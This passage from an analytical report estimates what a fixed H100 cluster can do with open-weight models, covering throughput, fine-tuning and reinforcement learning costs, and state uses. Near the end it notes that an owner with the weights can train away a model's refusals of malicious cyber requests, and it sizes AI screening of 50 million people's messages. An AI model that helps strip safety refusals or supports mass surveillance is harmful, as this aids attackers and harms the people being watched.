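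We can get a rough figure for Mistral Large 4 on an H100 from those 1,170 tokens. Mistral's model uses 1.6 times as many parameters per token, which lowers the figure to about 720. The H100 has 30% less memory bandwidth than the H200, which lowers it to about 500. The bandwidth adjustment would be too large for a small model. In SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — H100 vs H200 Performance per Dollar*, the cost per token on the two chips differs by less than 10%. The adjustment suits Mistral Large 4 better because, unlike gpt-oss 120B, it doesn't leave plenty of memory free.

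At 500 tokens per second per chip, a server generates about 440 tokens per second, enough for 30 simultaneous requests at 15 tokens per second each. The whole cluster could handle about 370,000 requests at once and generate 480 billion tokens a day. The true figures could easily be half or twice as large. By the same method, the 4,700 A100s in Russia's five clusters could handle roughly 5,500 to 10,500 simultaneous requests.

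Chatbot users pause to read and type. If a typical user has a reply in progress a tenth of the time, the cluster could serve about 3.7 million people at once. Agents work almost without pause and build up long contexts. An agent with a context of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 GB of cache, so only seven such agents fit on one server, or about 90,000 on the cluster.

The owner could fit many more agents by spreading each copy of the model over two servers. The pair would have 690 GB left for cache, enough for almost 100 such agents. But the chips would then have to exchange results over the network between servers, which is much slower than the links inside each server.

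### Output per chip from Hopper to Rubin

MLPerf, a set of industry tests run by the consortium MLCommons, includes DeepSeek's R1 model. The table combines the 2026 results in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* with NVIDIA's figures from the 2025 round. In the last column, the first token has to arrive within two seconds and later ones every 80 milliseconds.

| Chip | Round | Tokens per second per chip, no time limit | With time limit |
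|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2025 | 1,253 | 556 |
| B300, in a GB300 rack | 2025 | 5,842 | 2,907 |
| B300, in a GB300 rack | 2026 | 9,393 | 7,042 |
| Rubin (preview) | 2026 | 16,435 | 16,332 |

In the 2025 round, a B300 produced about five times as much as an H200. By 2026, the B300's output had risen another 60% in tests without a time limit and more than doubled in tests with one, mostly because of better software. The 2026 Rubin result is 13 to 29 times the 2025 H200 result, but this probably overstates the gap, because programmers can also improve Hopper software. If Hopper had gained as much from software as the B300 did, the gap would be 8 to 12 times. MLCommons hasn't verified the H200 figures.

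Newer chips also draw more power. The next table shows how much more output they produce than Hopper chips at the same speed per user in SemiAnalysis' tests.

| Model | Chips compared | Output per chip | Output per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, a trillion parameters, 4-bit | B300 and H200 | 2.1 to 2.5 times | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | B300 and H200 | 1.6 to 3.7 times | 1.1 to 2.7 times |
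| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 rack and H200 | 5.6 to 7.3 times | 3.6 to 4.7 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 rack and H100 | 12 to 26 times | about 7 to 16 times |

The Kimi row comes from SemiAnalysis' results for a trillion-parameter model, so it is the best guide to Mistral Large 4. The last figure is an estimate that assumes 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 2.1 per GB300 chip.

The H100 does much worse than the H200 on DeepSeek R1, even though both have the same arithmetic speed. At 45 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 739 tokens per second for an H100 and, at what seems to be nearly the same speed, 1,302 for an H200. R1's 8-bit weights fill 671 GB, just over the 640 GB of an H100 server, while an H200 server has 1,128 GB. An H100 owner therefore loses a lot of output when a model becomes slightly too large for one server. Gizmochina reports that CoreWeave split R1 over 16 H100s and over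 four GB300s, and got about six times as much output per chip from the GB300s. The same article describes the two setups as equal in performance, which would make it four times.

Nvidia advertises much larger gaps. According to TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026), the company calculated one of them, a 50x gain, by multiplying a tenfold gain in tokens per second for each user by a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt. An owner with a fixed power supply who doesn't need faster replies would get only the fivefold gain.

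Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers up to 30 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt in coding-agent tests, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*. In MLPerf, Rubin's largest lead over a GB300 rack was 3.7 times. Long agent sessions reuse many cached results, so they benefit more from large memory and fast links than MLPerf tests do. The ratio also depends on the speed each user gets. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, a GB300 chip's output fell from 82,770 to 6,029 tokens per second as the speed for each user rose from 103 to 234. A seller can therefore get almost any ratio by picking a speed at which the older system performs poorly. SemiAnalysis published no H200 results at those speeds.

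### Ornn's argument for the A100

Ornn's September 2026 paper, the source of the earlier figures on rented A100s, bases its case for old chips on the low cost of open-weight models. It compares 11 open and eight closed models with similar test scores. Ornn Data found that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. The cost advantage didn't hold at every score, and the best closed models scored higher than any open model in the sample.

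The paper estimates the cost of running open models on rented chips by dividing each chip's rent on 1 September by its published output. The "full use" case assumes that the chip is always busy and users don't mind waiting. The base case allows for idle capacity and, where data exist, uses tests with a time limit.

| Model and case | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, full use | $0.28 | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.16 |
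| Llama 2 70B, base case | $0.75 | $0.68 | $0.81 | $0.39 |
| gpt-oss-120b, full use | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.35 | $0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b, base case | $0.29 | $0.64 | $0.98 | $0.47 |

The A100 has the lowest cost per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. This is partly plausible because the model uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token and, at about 4 bits per parameter, fits on a single 80 GB chip. The A100's slower arithmetic and links therefore matter less than usual.

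But the evidence for the A100 result is thin. Ornn took the A100 and H100 speeds for gpt-oss-120b from outside tests with different software setups, and it estimated the A100's figures for Llama. A separate vendor test, *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), measured at most 1,674 output tokens per second from two A100s running gpt-oss-120b. If each chip rented for $1 an hour, a million output tokens would cost $0.33, close to Ornn's base case and almost three times its full-use figure of $0.12. Other settings might have raised the speed, so the test doesn't disprove the full-use figure, but the base case looks safer.

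Estimates of the H100's disadvantage against the B200 also vary by source. The B200 is 1.8 times cheaper at full use in Ornn's figures and more than four times cheaper in SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*. SemiAnalysis uses ownership cost instead of rent and requires 117 tokens per second for each user, a speed that favors newer hardware.

Ornn sells computing data, and its business benefits if investors believe that old chips hold their value. Even if its figures are right, they have little relevance to a seized cluster, because the owner pays no rent. An A100 can look cheap in Ornn's table because it rents for less than a newer chip. The owner of a frozen stock of chips cares how many tokens each chip and each megawatt produces, and the A100 has no advantage over newer chips on either measure.

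Ornn argues that long-running agents, batch jobs and reinforcement learning don't need the newest chips because they can tolerate slow replies. That is true when nobody is waiting for the result, but less so for agents with long contexts, which quickly fill an old server's memory.

### Fine-tuning

An owner can also adapt an open model to its own language, documents or tasks. The arithmetic for fine-tuning depends on the active parameters, so a billion tokens of training text for Mistral Large 4 takes

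6 × 52 billion × 1 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP.

At 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s do this in less than 18 minutes. T-Bank's adaptation of Qwen 2.5 used about 140 billion tokens. Adapting Mistral Large 4 on the same amount of text would take those 1,000 chips, only 1% of the cluster, less than two days.

Thirty percent utilization is a cautious assumption for a dense model. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), better software alone raised H100 utilization from 34% to 54% during 2024 when training a GPT-3-sized model. Mixture-of-experts models usually get lower utilization because the chips have to send tokens to and from whichever chip holds the right expert.

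The memory needed for training depends on all 1.05 trillion parameters. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the corrections to them and the running averages that guide those corrections. The total is about 17 TB, which requires at least 210 H100s before counting memory for the text itself. LoRA needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. It could run on two or three H100 servers, and training on the billion tokens would take about 18 hours with 16 chips.

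Mistral AI's *mistralai/Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* recommends the 8-bit version of the previous model for fine-tuning because it can be more precise than the 4-bit version. On the newest hardware, the standard LoRA fine-tuning test on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 24 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. But a government gains little by cutting a job from 18 minutes to seconds when its staff have spent months collecting the training text.

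### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In fine-tuning, a model learns from every token of the existing text, but in reinforcement learning it may receive only a single mark for success or failure after an attempt thousands of tokens long. Developers therefore need many attempts at each task.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 practice problems and the model makes 16 attempts at each, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 16 billion tokens. If an H100 generates 500 tokens per second when prompts are short, 1,000 H100s need about nine hours to produce the attempts. (Nvidia measured 1,253 tokens per second for an H200 running the smaller R1 model.) Training on all the attempts takes almost five more hours. One pass through the problems, including training, therefore takes nearly 50 times as long as fine-tuning on a billion tokens, and a full program involves many passes, failed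 experiments and changes to the scoring.

DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on reinforcement learning for R1. At $2 per chip-hour, that corresponds to about 147,000 chip-hours, 500 times as many as the 18-minute fine-tuning job uses. A thousand H100s could still supply them in six days.

Training a model to use tools can take much more computing. Each attempt at repairing software, for example, may involve reading a large program, running its tests and trying again, and the accelerators may sit idle while ordinary processors do that work. The owner also needs problems with answers that a computer can check, and people who can stop the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring system. A seized cluster could easily handle reinforcement learning on R1's scale, but would struggle to match the leading companies' current reinforcement learning, which can take a large part of the computing for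 a frontier model.

### Do new models renew old chips?

Open-weight models let an owner replace the most important software on a cluster without buying anything. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds, an owner who installs each new release stays about four months behind, however old the chips are. By the earlier calculation, an owner who instead trains its own models on a fixed stock of chips falls another seven months behind each year if algorithms improve threefold and the leaders' training runs grow fivefold annually.

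Small models are also improving. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist who runs Qwen 3.6 on three second-hand V100s. This 2026 model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about three billion per token. An old cluster can therefore serve more users every year at the same quality.

The largest open models are growing. Mistral's largest went from 675 billion parameters to 1.05 trillion in less than a year. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, which take up about 900 GB of memory at 4 bits each, including scaling factors, so every copy already needs two H100 servers. If the largest open models grew 1.6-fold a year for five more years, one copy would need about 15 servers. A cluster of 12,500 servers could still hold about 830 copies, so the owner wouldn't lose access to the models.

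The cluster would lose speed, however. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* notes that the network between servers is 18 times slower than the links inside a Blackwell rack. Very large models with many experts constantly send data between chips, which is why a rack of 72 connected chips beats any eight-chip server on V4 Pro. H100 owners can't fix this with software alone. New number formats are less of a problem, because software can work around them.

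The supply of models is harder to predict. Mistral's restriction on offering its model as a service shows that it wants to earn money from its open releases. According to news.at, Mistral also provides a specialized version of Mistral Large 4 for cyber defense to selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense. An owner who relied on public releases wouldn't get that version, and cyber defense is a field where a state might most want the best model available.

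Chinese developers publish the strongest open models, and they could stop for commercial reasons or because Beijing told them to. Yandex already faces this risk with Qwen. A cluster's owner would keep every model it had downloaded, but then neither its models nor its chips would improve. Sanctions would do less harm as long as releases continued, because someone else could download a model file of about a terabyte and pass it on.

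Open models may not restore a cluster's strategic value, mainly because rivals can download them too. Rivals can run the same model on newer chips, in more copies and at higher speed, while also using better closed models. A new open model lets the old chips do more, but their share of the world's inference capacity falls just as fast.

More computing power can also produce better answers from the same model. A rival with ten times as much can run the model longer on each problem, or run it ten times and keep the best result. The four-month lag in published models would then understate how far behind the cluster's owner was on hard problems.

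As long as developers keep publishing open-weight models, a fixed cluster can produce individual answers of close to frontier quality. But these models can't make up for how many more answers others can produce, and how much faster, with newer chips. How much this matters depends on what the state wants to do.

### Which state uses need scale

The table gives rough numbers of H100s for several tasks, using the estimates above. The workloads are invented but of a realistic size.

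| Use | Assumed workload | H100s needed | Does rivals' computing matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating documents | A million pages a day | about 30 | Hardly |
| Assistant for 500,000 officials | 5% have a request running at the busiest time | about 6,700 | Hardly |
| Screening private messages | 50 million people, 5,000 tokens each per day | about 5,800 | Hardly |
| Reinforcement learning on R1's scale | One run in a week | about 900 | Yes |
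| Finding software flaws | 10,000 agents with long contexts | about 11,400 | Yes |
| Training a model of Grok 4's size | One run in five months | 100,000 | Yes |

The first three uses together would take about an eighth of the cluster. They would be just as feasible in 2031 with the same chips, and would probably need less compute, because smaller models would do them well enough. This group includes surveillance. A government can read its own population's messages without keeping up with American laboratories, so an aging cluster would serve it for years. The government would need people to check the results, since even a low error rate produces many false alarms across 50 million people.

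An old cluster's usefulness for cyber operations depends more on what others have. An attacker can still use one to find flaws in neglected systems, such as those of a small company that hasn't updated its software. Mistral says its model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but an owner with the weights can train those refusals away, and Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. If the target is well defended, a rival with more and better agents may already have found and fixed the flaws the attacker is looking for. A defender with old chips has to find its own flaws before someone with more computing power does.

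Scientific and military research falls somewhere between. A few servers running one good model would be enough to help a small team of engineers write code, search the literature and check calculations. But if progress depends on trying thousands of designs, more computing helps directly, and a country that can add chips will pull ahead. Developing new AI systems is the extreme case, because experiments, reinforcement learning and large training runs all compete for the same fixed number of chips.
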